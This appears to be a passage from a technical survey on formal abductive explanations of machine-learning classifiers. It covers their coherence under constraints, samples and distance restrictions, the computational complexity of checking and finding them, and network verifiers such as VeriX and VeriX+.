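Under constraints, explanations for different classes can both match an input that the constraints rule out. For example, if κ(x) = f₁ ∨ f₂ and a constraint rules out (1, 0), then over the three feasible inputs, f₁ = 1 explains why (1, 1) has class 1, and f₂ = 0 explains why (0, 0) has class 0. Both explanations match (1, 0), so they are coherent only as long as the constraint holds. A data-entry error could produce that input.

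#### Why samples break it

Sample-based explanations agree with each other inside the sample but can conflict on inputs outside it. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. It classifies a mouse as a mammal, with the explanation that mice feed their young milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal, with the explanation that eagles lay eggs. A platypus does both, so one of the two explanations is false whichever class the classifier gives it. A sample without a platypus or a similar animal cannot reveal this.

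Amgoud and colleagues find the same problem in a real dataset of 101 zoo animals. Giving milk is a sample-based AXp for the antelope's class "mammal", and having feathers is one for the crow's class "bird". No animal in the data has both properties, but the two explanations don't rule out an animal that does.

Choosing carefully among the AXps of each input cannot always prevent such clashes. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method can give every sampled input at least one explanation, keep all explanations free of superfluous features and also guarantee coherence. Four inputs with three yes-or-no features are enough to show why.

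| Sampled input | Class | Only sample-based AXp |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | f₁ = 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | f₁ = 0, f₃ = 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | f₂ = 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | f₂ = 0, f₃ = 1 |

Any AXp for the first input, (1, 0, 0), must fix feature 1, because (0, 0, 0) differs from it only in that feature and has the other class. Fixing feature 1 is also enough, since no other sampled input has f₁ = 1. By the same reasoning, the only AXp for (0, 1, 1) is f₂ = 1. The unsampled input (1, 1, 0) matches both AXps, and neither decision has another AXp to choose.

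Amgoud and colleagues therefore restore coherence by allowing superfluous features, and they describe two practical ways to do so. The first uses "irrefutable" explanations. An irrefutable explanation is a weak AXp over the sample that conflicts with no weak AXp for a sampled input of another class. This condition is so strict that an irrefutable explanation for the antelope has 14 of the 16 features, and removing any one makes it refutable. The method can also discard explanations that are true over 𝔽.

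The other way is to train a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every sampled input, then explain the tree over 𝔽. On the zoo data, the tree first tests whether an animal gives milk, which separates mammals from other animals. "Gives milk" can therefore remain the explanation for the antelope, while the crow's explanation must include "gives no milk". These explanations are short and coherent, but they describe the tree, and the classifier may behave differently on any animal outside the data.

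#### Why balls break it

Distance-restricted explanations of different inputs use different balls, so the proof of coherence covers only inputs that lie in both balls. In the three-feature example with ε = 1, {1} explains why (1, 1, 1) has class 1. The input (1, 5, 5) has class 0, and its AXp is the empty set. Every input within distance 1 of (1, 5, 5) has x₂ + x₃ ≥ 8, so class 1 would require x₁ ≥ 2, which is not possible for this classifier. The empty set fits every input, including (1, 1, 1), which has class 1.

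Coherence does constrain the explanations where balls overlap. The balls of radius 1 around (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3) both contain (1, 2, 2). The explanation {1} for (1, 1, 1) guarantees that (1, 2, 2) has class 1. Since (1, 3, 3) has class 0, its explanation cannot match (1, 2, 2), which rules out {1}. Its AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

A distance-restricted explanation is therefore safe to apply to another input only after checking that the input is within ε of v. Treating this condition as part of the explanation removes the conflicts.

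### A table of properties

Cooper and Amgoud compare eleven types of explanation on seven properties. All eleven have three of these properties: every decision has an explanation, no explanation is empty, and no explanation violates a constraint. Coherence is one of the four properties that separate them. The other three are:

- Irreducibility, which means that an explanation has no superfluous feature.
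- Independence, which means that no explanation of a decision implies another explanation of it under the constraints, unless the implication also holds in reverse.
- Non-equivalence, which means that no two explanations of a decision have the same coverage.

| Type of explanation | Irreducible | Coherent | Independent | Non-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AXp over 𝔽 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
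| AXp over 𝔽 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AXp over the feasible inputs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coverage-based | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimal coverage-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preferred coverage-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample-based weak AXp | No | No | No | No |
| Sample-based AXp | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sample-based, coverage-based | No | No | No | No |
| Sample-based, minimal coverage-based | Yes | No | No | No |
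| Sample-based, preferred coverage-based | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Weak AXps and coverage-based explanations fail irreducibility because both may contain superfluous features.

All five sample-based types lack coherence. Cooper and Amgoud use a sample of four second-hand cars to show that comparing coverage does not help. The three expensive cars have powerful engines, and the cheap one is red with a medium engine. "Powerful engine" and "red" each have the largest possible coverage in their class, yet a red car with a powerful engine would match both.

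Independence fails for AXps when one condition implies another, as "pregnant" implied "woman" in the earlier example. Coverage-based explanations keep only the more general condition, but this can fail on a sample that lacks inputs distinguishing the two. If the sample contains no women who are not pregnant, "woman" and "pregnant" cover the same sampled people, so both are kept. The preferred version keeps only one of them, but not necessarily the more general one.

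Most failures of non-equivalence occur when two features always have equal values, since fixing either one gives the same coverage. Preferred explanations pass by definition. Unrestricted explanations pass only because the table measures their coverage over 𝔽, where different sets of features always have different coverage. For κ(x) = f₁ ∨ f₂ and v = (1, 1), the AXps {1} and {2} cover different inputs in 𝔽, but the same feasible inputs if f₁ and f₂ must be equal. The independence column does take constraints into account for these two rows, so the last two columns use different standards for them.

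Preferred coverage-based explanations over the feasible inputs are the only type with all seven properties. But none of the properties requires an explanation to use the features that the classifier uses, and the choice between tied explanations can favor one that uses other features instead.

The table omits distance-restricted explanations, but the same tests apply to them. They can be empty, and they are coherent only where balls overlap. If there are no other constraints, the AXps of a decision are independent and non-equivalent within the ball. For any two distinct AXps X and X′, some feature i is in X but not in X′. Because i is not superfluous in X, some input in the ball differs from v on i. Resetting all its other features to their values in v gives an input that is no further from v, so it is also in the ball. This input matches X′ but not X, so X does not cover everything that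 X′ covers. Swapping the two sets proves the converse. The argument fails under constraints because the reset input may be infeasible.

### Wrong or unknown constraints

Amir and colleagues adopt the term "socially misaligned" for explanations that ignore which inputs occur, since such explanations can give users biased and unhelpful information. But if a restricted domain leaves out inputs that do occur, the guarantee may fail on them.

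Whether an explanation still holds when its domain constraint is false depends on the margin for error. In the three-feature example, the explanation {1} relied on x₂ + x₃ = 2, but x₁ = 1 guarantees class 1 whenever x₂ + x₃ ≤ 4. The explanation therefore still holds if real inputs have sums between 1 and 3, but fails if an input such as (1, 5, 5) can occur. A user who knows the limit is 4 can judge whether the explanation is safe to rely on, much as a critical radius shows how far a distance-restricted explanation extends. Finding the exact limit may be impractical for a large network, but users can still repeat the check with looser constraints.

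### Problems inside and outside the ball

A distance-restricted explanation needs a radius instead of constraints, and for images the useful range may be small. According to *FAME* (2026), on complex tasks such as ImageNet, even a network trained for robustness may have provably safe regions that span only a few pixels. A ball small enough to give a short explanation may then contain only images that look the same as v.

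A distance-restricted explanation can be defended as the answer to a question that specifies the radius. *FAME* uses these explanations to understand why a prediction is or is not robust to a given range of changes, which is a sensible question even when the range is narrow. The answer becomes misleading when a reader takes it for an unrestricted one. *FAME* uses "abductive explanation" and "distance-restricted explanation" as synonyms, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which guarantee applies.

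An input close to v can also be unrealistic. For example, the infeasible input (0.6, 1.4, 1.4) is only 0.4 from v. Adding constraints, where they are known, excludes such inputs. Otherwise, these inputs can lengthen an explanation but cannot make its guarantee false.

A distance-restricted explanation guarantees nothing outside the ball, and this limitation has no comparable solution. A larger radius extends the guarantee but usually requires fixing more features.

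### Local robustness as an assurance

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, raise this last objection to robustness testing in general. A classifier is locally robust at v if no input within distance ε of v has a different class, in which case the empty set is an AXp in the terms used here. It is globally robust if it is locally robust at every v with the same ε.

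No non-constant classifier with real-valued features is globally robust, however small ε is. Take two inputs with different classes and the midpoint between them. The midpoint's class differs from that of at least one of the two inputs, so we can repeat the step with the midpoint and that input. Each step halves the distance, so eventually two inputs with different classes lie within ε of each other. For categorical features, we can start from one input and change one feature at a time until we reach the other. The class must change at some step, so two inputs that differ in a single feature have different classes.

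Their simplest example is a linear classifier with one feature, trained on five values: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The learned threshold is about 0.6946. The classifier is not robust at the threshold for any ε, but it would pass a robustness test on the training data for any ε below 0.0054, because the training value closest to the threshold is 0.7.

They also searched 13 networks with binarized weights, trained on handwritten digits or small colour photographs, for pairs of inputs a minimal step apart with different classes. A solver given two copies of each network found a pair every time, usually within seconds and in 158 seconds at most. Because the proof guarantees that such pairs exist, the experiment mainly shows that they are easy to find. The search allowed any grid of pixel values, so the pairs need not resemble digits or photographs.

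From this, Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to establish robustness are misguided, and that competitions which test networks on randomly chosen inputs are wrong when they declare a network robust. They are right to reject any claim that a network is robust everywhere because it passed at selected inputs, but a proof of local robustness at v still holds at v. Global robustness, as defined here, is an unreasonable standard, since even a perfect classifier must change its answer somewhere. In the one-feature example with ε = 0.005, robustness fails only within 0.005 of the threshold, a band that covers 1 per cent of the range from 0 to 1. The practical importance of these failures depends on how many real inputs fall in that band.

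Izza and Marques-Silva consider several replies of this kind:

- One can draw test inputs from a realistic distribution, but this gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The distribution itself is an estimate from a tiny part of the input space, and an unlikely input can still occur.
- One can check robustness on a finite list of inputs, but if all future inputs were known, nobody would need a classifier.
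- One can let the classifier abstain on inputs where it cannot be shown to be robust, which changes the classifier.
- One can exclude impossible inputs through constraints, which they leave to future work.

The last reply can work because the proof requires inputs between the two classes to be admissible. If only the five training values were possible, the one-feature classifier would be globally robust for every ε below 0.3.

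The critique applies less to distance-restricted explanations, which concern a single decision from the start. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves recommend robustness tools for computing them. They also show that for every non-constant classifier with real-valued features, some instances have a non-empty explanation at every distance ε, because they lie exactly where the class changes. In the three-feature example, v = (0.5, 1, 1) is such an instance, since 4x₁ and x₂ + x₃ both equal 2. Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ or x₃ by any amount changes the class, so the only AXp is {1, 2, 3}, however small the ball. Under the constraint x₂ + x₃ = 2, fixing x₁ alone is enough to guarantee the class at every distance.

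## How hard explanations are to check and to find

An explanation's guarantee is useful only if a program can establish it in reasonable time. That time depends on the type of classifier, the admissible inputs, and whether the explanation can be any AXp or must be a smallest one. Computational complexity theory describes how the time grows with problem size, here mainly the length of the classifier's description, such as a network's weights. A program could check an explanation by reading through the classifier's truth table, but the table is usually far longer than this description.

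### Complexity classes and oracles

The theory sorts problems with yes-or-no answers into classes.

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. The assignment is the certificate.
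- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. An example is whether a formula is false under every assignment.

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a given kind in one step. Letting the program that checks certificates call a SAT oracle extends NP to a larger class called Σ₂ᴾ. A typical problem in Σ₂ᴾ is to decide whether there is an A such that every B has some property. For the class Π₂ᴾ, it is to decide whether for every A there is a suitable B. Together, the two classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, above NP and coNP.

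A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. No NP-hard or coNP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Most researchers believe P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

These results do not imply that any of the tasks takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have supported that claim, but it turned out to be false in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The new SAT algorithm does not make explanations faster to compute, because it is an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory, according to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026).

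### Checking a set of features

The basic task is to decide whether a given set X is a weak AXp. One counterexample proves that it is not, and a program can verify a counterexample by running the classifier on it. The problem is therefore in coNP for every classifier that runs in polynomial time.

Checking whether a set of features is a weak AXp is also coNP-hard in general. Given any formula φ, let the features be its variables x and one extra variable y, all yes-or-no. Let κ(x, y) = φ(x) ∨ y, and let v set every feature to 0. If φ is true at v, it is satisfiable. Otherwise v has class 0, and when only y = 0 is fixed, any counterexample is an assignment that makes φ true. In that case, {y} is a weak AXp exactly when φ has no satisfying assignment, so a fast method for checking weak AXps would also solve SAT quickly.

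*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that this hardness carries over to ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of its inputs. One neuron can compute "not x" as max(1 − x, 0). Another can compute "x₁ and x₂" as max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations. Combining the two also gives "or", so a program can turn any formula into an equivalent network in polynomial time. Checking a weak AXp of a ReLU network is therefore coNP-complete.

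For some models, the check takes polynomial time. In a decision tree, a program can go through the leaves of other classes and see whether the fixed values allow an input to reach any of them. For a linear classifier, it can compute the lowest and highest scores possible with those values fixed.

### Finding one explanation

The deletion procedure finds an AXp with one check for each of the m features. Cooper and Amgoud therefore place finding an AXp in FPᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomially many calls to a SAT oracle, where the answer can be an object rather than a yes or no.

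A real solver can provide more information than an oracle that only answers yes or no. As Izza and colleagues point out in their work on decision trees, a SAT solver returns the satisfying assignment it finds, and if there is none, most solvers return a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. For explanations, the satisfying assignment is a counterexample. The contradictory subset is even more useful, because the fixed features in it form a weak AXp, so the procedure can free all the others at once.

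When the check takes polynomial time, so does finding one AXp. This covers decision trees, linear classifiers and monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the class. In an example from Marques-Silva, four marks from 0 to 10 determine a grade, with v = (10, 10, 5, 0) and grade A, the best. Marks left free, meaning not fixed at their values in v, give the lowest grade when they are all 0. Setting the first mark to 0 lowers the grade to C, and setting the second to 0 lowers it to E, so both stay fixed. Setting the third to 0 leaves an A, and the fourth is already 0, so both can be left free. The AXp is {1, 2}, found with a few runs of the classifier and no search.

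Izza and colleagues list other families of classifiers for which finding one AXp takes polynomial time, including naive Bayes classifiers and several kinds of logical circuit. They add that for some families the task is hard in theory but efficient in practice. A worst-case result concerns the most difficult classifiers of a given type, and trained models may be much easier to explain.

### Finding a smallest explanation

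Complexity theory treats this task as a yes-or-no question: is there a weak AXp with at most k features? A program that can answer it for every k can find the smallest size. In symbols, the question is whether

∃X with |X| ≤ k such that ∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c.

Deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists has the "is there an A such that every B" form of problems in Σ₂ᴾ. It is difficult because there are many candidate sets and each one is hard to check. With 40 features there are 847,660,528 sets of size ten, and for a general classifier, checking even one is coNP-complete. A proposed set is therefore not an NP certificate, because no known polynomial-time program can confirm that it suffices.

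Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks. They show hardness by reducing from an older problem, deciding whether a known implicant of a formula contains a sufficiently short one. For decision trees, the problem is NP-complete, since checking a set of features is easy but choosing the set is still hard.

Their proof for trees starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a smallest dominating set in a directed graph without cycles. A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every other vertex has an incoming edge from one of them. For example, in the graph with edges 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 2 → 4, each vertex gets a feature that is 0 or 1. The corresponding tree tests features 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, stopping at the first that is 0. It then tests the features of the vertices that have an edge into that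 vertex, and returns class 1 if any of them is 1 and class 0 otherwise. If all four features are 1, the tree returns class 1.

The tree has four leaves of class 0, and the inputs that reach them have minimal difference sets {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} from the all-ones input. Each set consists of a vertex and the vertices with edges into it. A weak AXp must intersect all four sets, which is also the condition for a dominating set. The AXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and {1, 2} is the smallest. The deletion procedure finds one of the two quickly. A fast method that always found a smallest AXp would also solve the dominating set problem quickly.

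For linear classifiers, a program can find even a smallest AXp in polynomial time by ranking the features and taking the top ones, as Fernandes and Rocha do for accepted inputs. Marques-Silva reports that the same is true of naive Bayes classifiers.

Finding an explanation that is even nearly as short as possible can also be hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that for distance-restricted explanations of ReLU networks, it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard to approximate the smallest size within a factor of m^(1/2 − α), for any α > 0. When m is 784, √m is 28, but the theorem describes growth as m increases and sets no limit for networks of one particular size.

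Smallest contrastive explanations (CXps) are easier to find than smallest abductive ones. Deciding whether a CXp with at most k features exists is in NP, because a single counterexample that changes at most k features proves that one does. Barceló and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and takes polynomial time for decision trees and linear classifiers. They also use the problem to compare shallow networks with deep ones, treating k as a small number separate from the size of the network. For networks whose weights have few digits, they conclude that the problem is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36. This conclusion needs an assumption, stronger than P ≠ NP, about a hierarchy of circuit problems.

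They propose using such results to compare how interpretable different models are, but acknowledge that their notion may not be the right one. By this standard, trees and linear models are both more interpretable than neural networks, but which of the two is more interpretable depends on the task. A smallest AXp is easier to find for a linear model, while counting the class 1 inputs that match some fixed values is easier for a tree. The standard also doesn't account for the length of the explanations.

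### Constraints and coverage

Checking an explanation remains coNP-complete when only feasible inputs are admissible, provided that a program can test in polynomial time whether an input satisfies the constraints. The problem is in coNP because a counterexample still certifies that a candidate explanation fails, and it is coNP-hard because having no constraints is a special case. The deletion procedure still needs at most one check per feature.

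However, constraints can make an easy check hard, even for a simple model. Suppose a decision tree tests only feature y and returns its value. Let the constraint be that y is 0 or a formula φ is true, and let v be all zeros, so its class is 0. A feasible counterexample must have y = 1 and therefore make φ true. The empty set is thus a weak AXp exactly when φ has no satisfying assignment, so checking is coNP-complete.

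Coverage-based explanations are harder still. To confirm that a weak AXp X is coverage-based, one must show that every set with strictly larger coverage has a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this "for every A, is there a B" question is Π₂ᴾ-complete, so comparing coverage moves even the check from the first level of the polynomial hierarchy to the second.

Finding a coverage-based explanation takes at most m such checks. The method starts from a weak AXp and replaces it whenever another weak AXp strictly subsumes it. The number of replacements is limited because each one enlarges the coverage and so removes at least one feature from the set on which all covered inputs agree with v. Making the final result minimal takes up to 2m further calls to a SAT solver, and choosing one representative among ties does not raise the complexity.

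### When a detector defines the domain

If a second model, the detector π, decides which inputs are admissible, reasoning about π can be harder than reasoning about the classifier. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining a model of the detector's type.

A slightly adapted version of their proof shows why. Let g be a model that is hard to explain at v. A decision tree with one long branch can return 1 for v and 0 for every other input. Let the detector accept only v and the inputs that g classifies differently from v. The tree also classifies every accepted input other than v differently from v, so a set of features is a weak AXp of the tree under this detector exactly when it is a weak AXp of g. Explaining this simple tree therefore requires solving the original problem for g.

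When the detector is a ReLU network, checking a weak AXp of a decision tree becomes coNP-complete. Finding a smallest weak AXp goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᴾ-complete for decision trees, and from polynomial time to Σ₂ᴾ-complete for linear classifiers. If the classifier is also a ReLU network, adding a network detector does not raise the complexity class, because a single network can compute what the two compute together.

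Amir and colleagues call a type of model self-aligned if a single model of that type can serve as both the classifier and the detector. Neural networks are self-aligned for the reason just given. Decision trees are also self-aligned, because attaching a copy of the classifier's tree to each accepting leaf of the detector's tree produces a single tree whose size is at most roughly the product of the two trees' sizes.

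Linear classifiers are not self-aligned unless P = NP. Suppose κ(x) = 1 when 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ + 13x₄ is at least 17, and a linear detector accepts x when the same sum is at least 16. For v = (1, 1, 1, 1), a counterexample is an accepted input with κ(x) = 0, so its sum must be exactly 16. Finding one means solving the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a target. Here 3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8 both equal 16, so one counterexample differs from v in features 2 and 3, and the other differs in feature 4. The problem is easy with four numbers, but subset sum is NP-complete for long lists of large numbers. A single linear constraint, such as a minimum total, can therefore make a linear classifier hard to explain.

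Amir and colleagues also claim self-alignment for free binary decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees, but their branches may merge, and no path tests a feature twice. This claim is false unless P = NP. A SAT formula with three literals per clause can be encoded by giving each occurrence of a variable its own feature. One small diagram can then check that all copies of each variable agree by testing the features variable by variable, and another can check that every clause is true by testing them clause by clause. An input that passes both checks satisfies the formula. Finding a counterexample therefore takes polynomial time for a single diagram but can be as hard as SAT when the classifier and the detector are both diagrams of this type.

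### Samples

Sample-based explanations avoid the search for counterexamples because the sample lists all the admissible inputs. With m features and n sampled inputs, checking a weak AXp takes O(mn) time, meaning time at most proportional to mn. The deletion procedure repeats this check for each feature, so it takes O(m²n) time. Cooper and Amgoud use m for the samples and n for the features, so they write these bounds as O(mn) and O(mn²).

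For 784 features and 10,000 sampled inputs, the two bounds correspond to about 7.8 million and 6.1 billion comparisons. A program can make the second number much smaller by recording, for each counterexample, how many fixed features currently distinguish it from v. It can then test each removal by checking each counterexample once, so finding an AXp takes O(mn) in total.

The coverage-based versions also remain polynomial, and finding one takes O(m²n²) time. Finding a smallest sample-based AXp is still NP-hard, because every instance of the smallest-hitting-set problem can be expressed as an instance of this task. Any collection of non-empty sets can be the difference sets of a sample in which v is all ones and each set has a counterexample with zeros on that set and ones elsewhere.

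### Distance restrictions on ReLU networks

For a distance-restricted explanation, each check determines whether changing the free features can produce an adversarial example within distance ε of v. Replacing every fixed feature with its constant value turns this into an ordinary robustness query on a smaller network, which an existing robustness verifier can examine. For example, if a neuron computes max(2x₁ + x₃, 0) and feature 1 is fixed at 1, the neuron becomes max(x₃ + 2, 0).

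The query is still coNP-complete. With real-valued features, a counterexample may have infinitely many digits, so it may not be a short certificate. Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead use the list of neurons with positive weighted sums as the certificate. The network is linear once this list is fixed, so under l∞ or l₁ a linear program can find a matching counterexample, if one exists, in polynomial time. They also prove that finding a smallest distance-restricted AXp is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, as in the unrestricted case.

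A smaller radius does not make the worst case easier, because a network's first layer can magnify small differences from v. Checking a ball of radius 0.01 in one network can therefore be the same problem as checking a ball of radius 1 in another. The exception is l₀ with yes-or-no features and a small fixed radius. For example, changing at most two of 784 black-or-white pixels gives only 307,721 inputs, counting the original, and a program can test them one by one.

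For the other distances, the benefit is practical. In the small network from Kolárik and colleagues, the second neuron computes max(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃, 0), and its weighted sum at v = (1, 1, 3) is −3. Within l∞ distance 0.5 of v, the sum can change by at most 1.5, so it stays negative. The neuron therefore outputs 0 throughout the ball, and the verifier can ignore it. Over the full input space, the neuron can be on or off. N such undecided neurons have up to 2ᴺ combinations to consider, so settling most of the neurons in advance can save a lot of work.

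### Probabilities, and local against global explanations

Tolerating a few counterexamples generally makes the problem harder. One counterexample no longer rules out an explanation, so a program must determine what share of the matching inputs have class c. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions that are each easy to verify, and researchers believe it is harder than the second level of the hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the matching inputs of one class is #P-complete for both ReLU networks and linear classifiers. For linear classifiers, though, a program can approximate the count efficiently, which is consistent with the tolerance-based method of Subercaseaux and colleagues.

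For ReLU networks, Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding a smallest probabilistic explanation is NPᴾᴾ-hard. This class is NP with an oracle that decides whether a probability exceeds a threshold. They also study explanations that replace the free features with a single fixed alternative, such as a blank token in a text. Checking a candidate set of features then takes one run of the network, but finding a smallest set that passes the check is still NP-complete.

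Decision trees show most clearly how losing monotonicity makes explanations harder to find. If the features are independent, a program can compute the probability exactly by adding up the contributions of the leaves. But Arenas and colleagues proved that finding even one minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard, because checking that no single feature can be removed no longer shows that an explanation is minimal. The same task takes polynomial time when the guarantee is absolute.

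The probability becomes monotone again when averaged over all inputs, as in the global definition from *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Bassan and colleagues use this to show that finding a minimal global probabilistic explanation of a decision tree takes polynomial time when the features are independent. If the distribution comes from a finite dataset, the result extends to any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The local version remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with such a dataset. The paper also proves that a greedy method comes within a bounded factor of the smallest global explanation when the features are independent, and that no polynomial-time method can do this for local explanations unless P = NP.

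Global explanations are not always easier, though. With an absolute guarantee, a global sufficient reason must fix the class for every input, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) contains a proof that checking one is hard even for a linear classifier. The earlier numbers illustrate it. Let the class be 1 when

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ + 13x₄ + ½x₅ ≥ 16¼.

Feature 5 can change the class only if the first four terms add up to exactly 16. Checking whether {1, 2, 3, 4} is a global sufficient reason therefore means solving a subset-sum problem. For one input, the same check takes a single addition. The 2026 results depend on averaging the probability over all inputs, so they do not provide a faster way to explain one decision.

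The table compares the local definitions, where m is the number of features and n is the number of sampled inputs. Its last column is about deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists.

| Classifier and admissible inputs | Check a given set | Find a minimal explanation | Find a smallest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, all inputs | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
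| Decision tree, all inputs | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| ReLU network, all inputs | coNP-complete | At most m checks | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ReLU network, feasible inputs | coNP-complete | At most m checks | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ReLU network, inputs within distance ε | coNP-complete | At most m checks | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Decision tree, inputs accepted by a network detector | coNP-complete | At most m checks | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
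| General classifier, coverage-based under constraints | Π₂ᴾ-complete | At most m checks and 2m SAT calls | – |
| Any classifier, sampled inputs | O(mn) | O(m²n) or better | NP-complete |
| Decision tree, probabilistic with independent features | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| ReLU network, probabilistic | Requires counting (#P-complete) | NP-hard | NPᴾᴾ-hard |

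## Computing distance-restricted explanations with network verifiers

Each check in the search for a distance-restricted explanation is a robustness query. A program called a verifier tries to find a counterexample within the ball by varying only the free features, or to prove that none exists.

The deletion procedure needs one such query per feature. A feature stays free after a proof and fixed after a counterexample.

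### How a verifier bounds a network

Most verifiers begin by bounding the network's outputs over a whole box of inputs at once. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to follow by hand. Its three features range from 0 to 1, and the input is v = (0, 1, 1). The first two hidden neurons both compute 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, and the third computes x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃. With outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃, the scores of the two classes are

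s₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ and s₂ = h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃ + 10.

At v the scores are 15 and 46, so the network returns class 2. Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest value of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. Class 2 is certain if the lowest s₂ exceeds the highest s₁. With ε = 1 under l∞, each free feature can take any value from 0 to 1. The deletion procedure runs as follows.

| Free features | h₁ and h₂ | h₃ | s₁ | s₂ | Outcome |
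|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 7 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Proved; 1 stays free |
| 1, 2 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Proved; 2 stays free |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 22 | 10 to 55 | Not proved; 3 stays fixed |

The result is {3}, which Bassan and colleagues call minimal. But s₂ − s₁ equals 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 19x₃ + 10, which is at least 10 everywhere in the box, so the class never changes there and the only AXp is the empty set. Interval arithmetic misses this because it compares the highest s₁, reached at (1, 1, 1), with the lowest s₂, reached at (0, 0, 0), even though no single input produces both.

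A smaller box reduces the error. At ε = 0.5 with all three features free, s₁ lies between 7.5 and 18.5 and s₂ between 28 and 50.5, so the same arithmetic proves that the empty set suffices. Fixing features also shrinks the box, so the early queries of the deletion procedure are easier than the late ones.

Stronger verifiers bound the difference between two scores directly and replace constant bounds with linear functions of the inputs. The main remaining error comes from ReLU neurons whose weighted sum could have either sign. A branch-and-bound verifier splits the query into two cases for such a neuron, one where the sum is negative and one where it is not. Between splits, it searches for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient. A verifier that can split every such neuron and solve the resulting cases exactly is complete, meaning it always finds a proof or a counterexample,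 but each split can double the number of cases.

### The order of the features

VeriX, by Wu and colleagues, is a deletion procedure of this kind. The order of removal affects the size of the explanation, so VeriX first ranks the pixels by how much the network's confidence changes when each one is blanked or inverted. Blanking or inverting a pixel can change its value by far more than ε. Its successor VeriX+, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, instead lets each pixel vary on its own by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first.

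The earlier three-feature classifier shows why this helps. Its class at v = (1, 1, 1) stays the same as long as s = 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ is not negative, and s starts at 2. At ε = 0.45 under l∞, varying feature 1 can lower s to 0.2, while varying feature 2 or 3 can lower it only to 1.55. A procedure that uses this ranking starts with features 2 and 3 and returns {1}, but one that starts with feature 1 returns {2, 3}. The ranking is a heuristic because it measures the effect of varying each feature alone, not several together.

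### Freeing features in batches

VeriX+ can also reduce the number of queries by trying to free a run of consecutive features at once and halving the run if the query fails. By monotonicity, freeing the whole run is safe exactly when freeing its features one after another is safe, so with a complete verifier this binary search returns the same explanation as the one-by-one procedure. If only the last of 64 features is necessary, the search takes 12 queries instead of 64. In the worst case, where every feature is necessary, it takes 1,535 queries for 1,024 features instead of 1,024.

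QuickXplain, an older algorithm that VeriX+ offers as an alternative, also splits the features into halves. If it cannot free the first half, it tries the second half before splitting either. This can change the order of removal and therefore the result. In the worst case, it makes 2(m − 1) queries.

To prove that a digit remains a "2", a verifier may have to rule out nine other digits separately. VeriX+ can also avoid some of these checks by starting with the highest-scoring of the nine, since it can stop as soon as one cannot be ruled out.

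The table compares VeriX with the binary-search version of VeriX+ on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The radius is 5 per cent of the brightness range for MNIST and 1 per cent for the other two. The averages cover the first 100 test images, excluding those with an empty explanation.

| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
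|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 |
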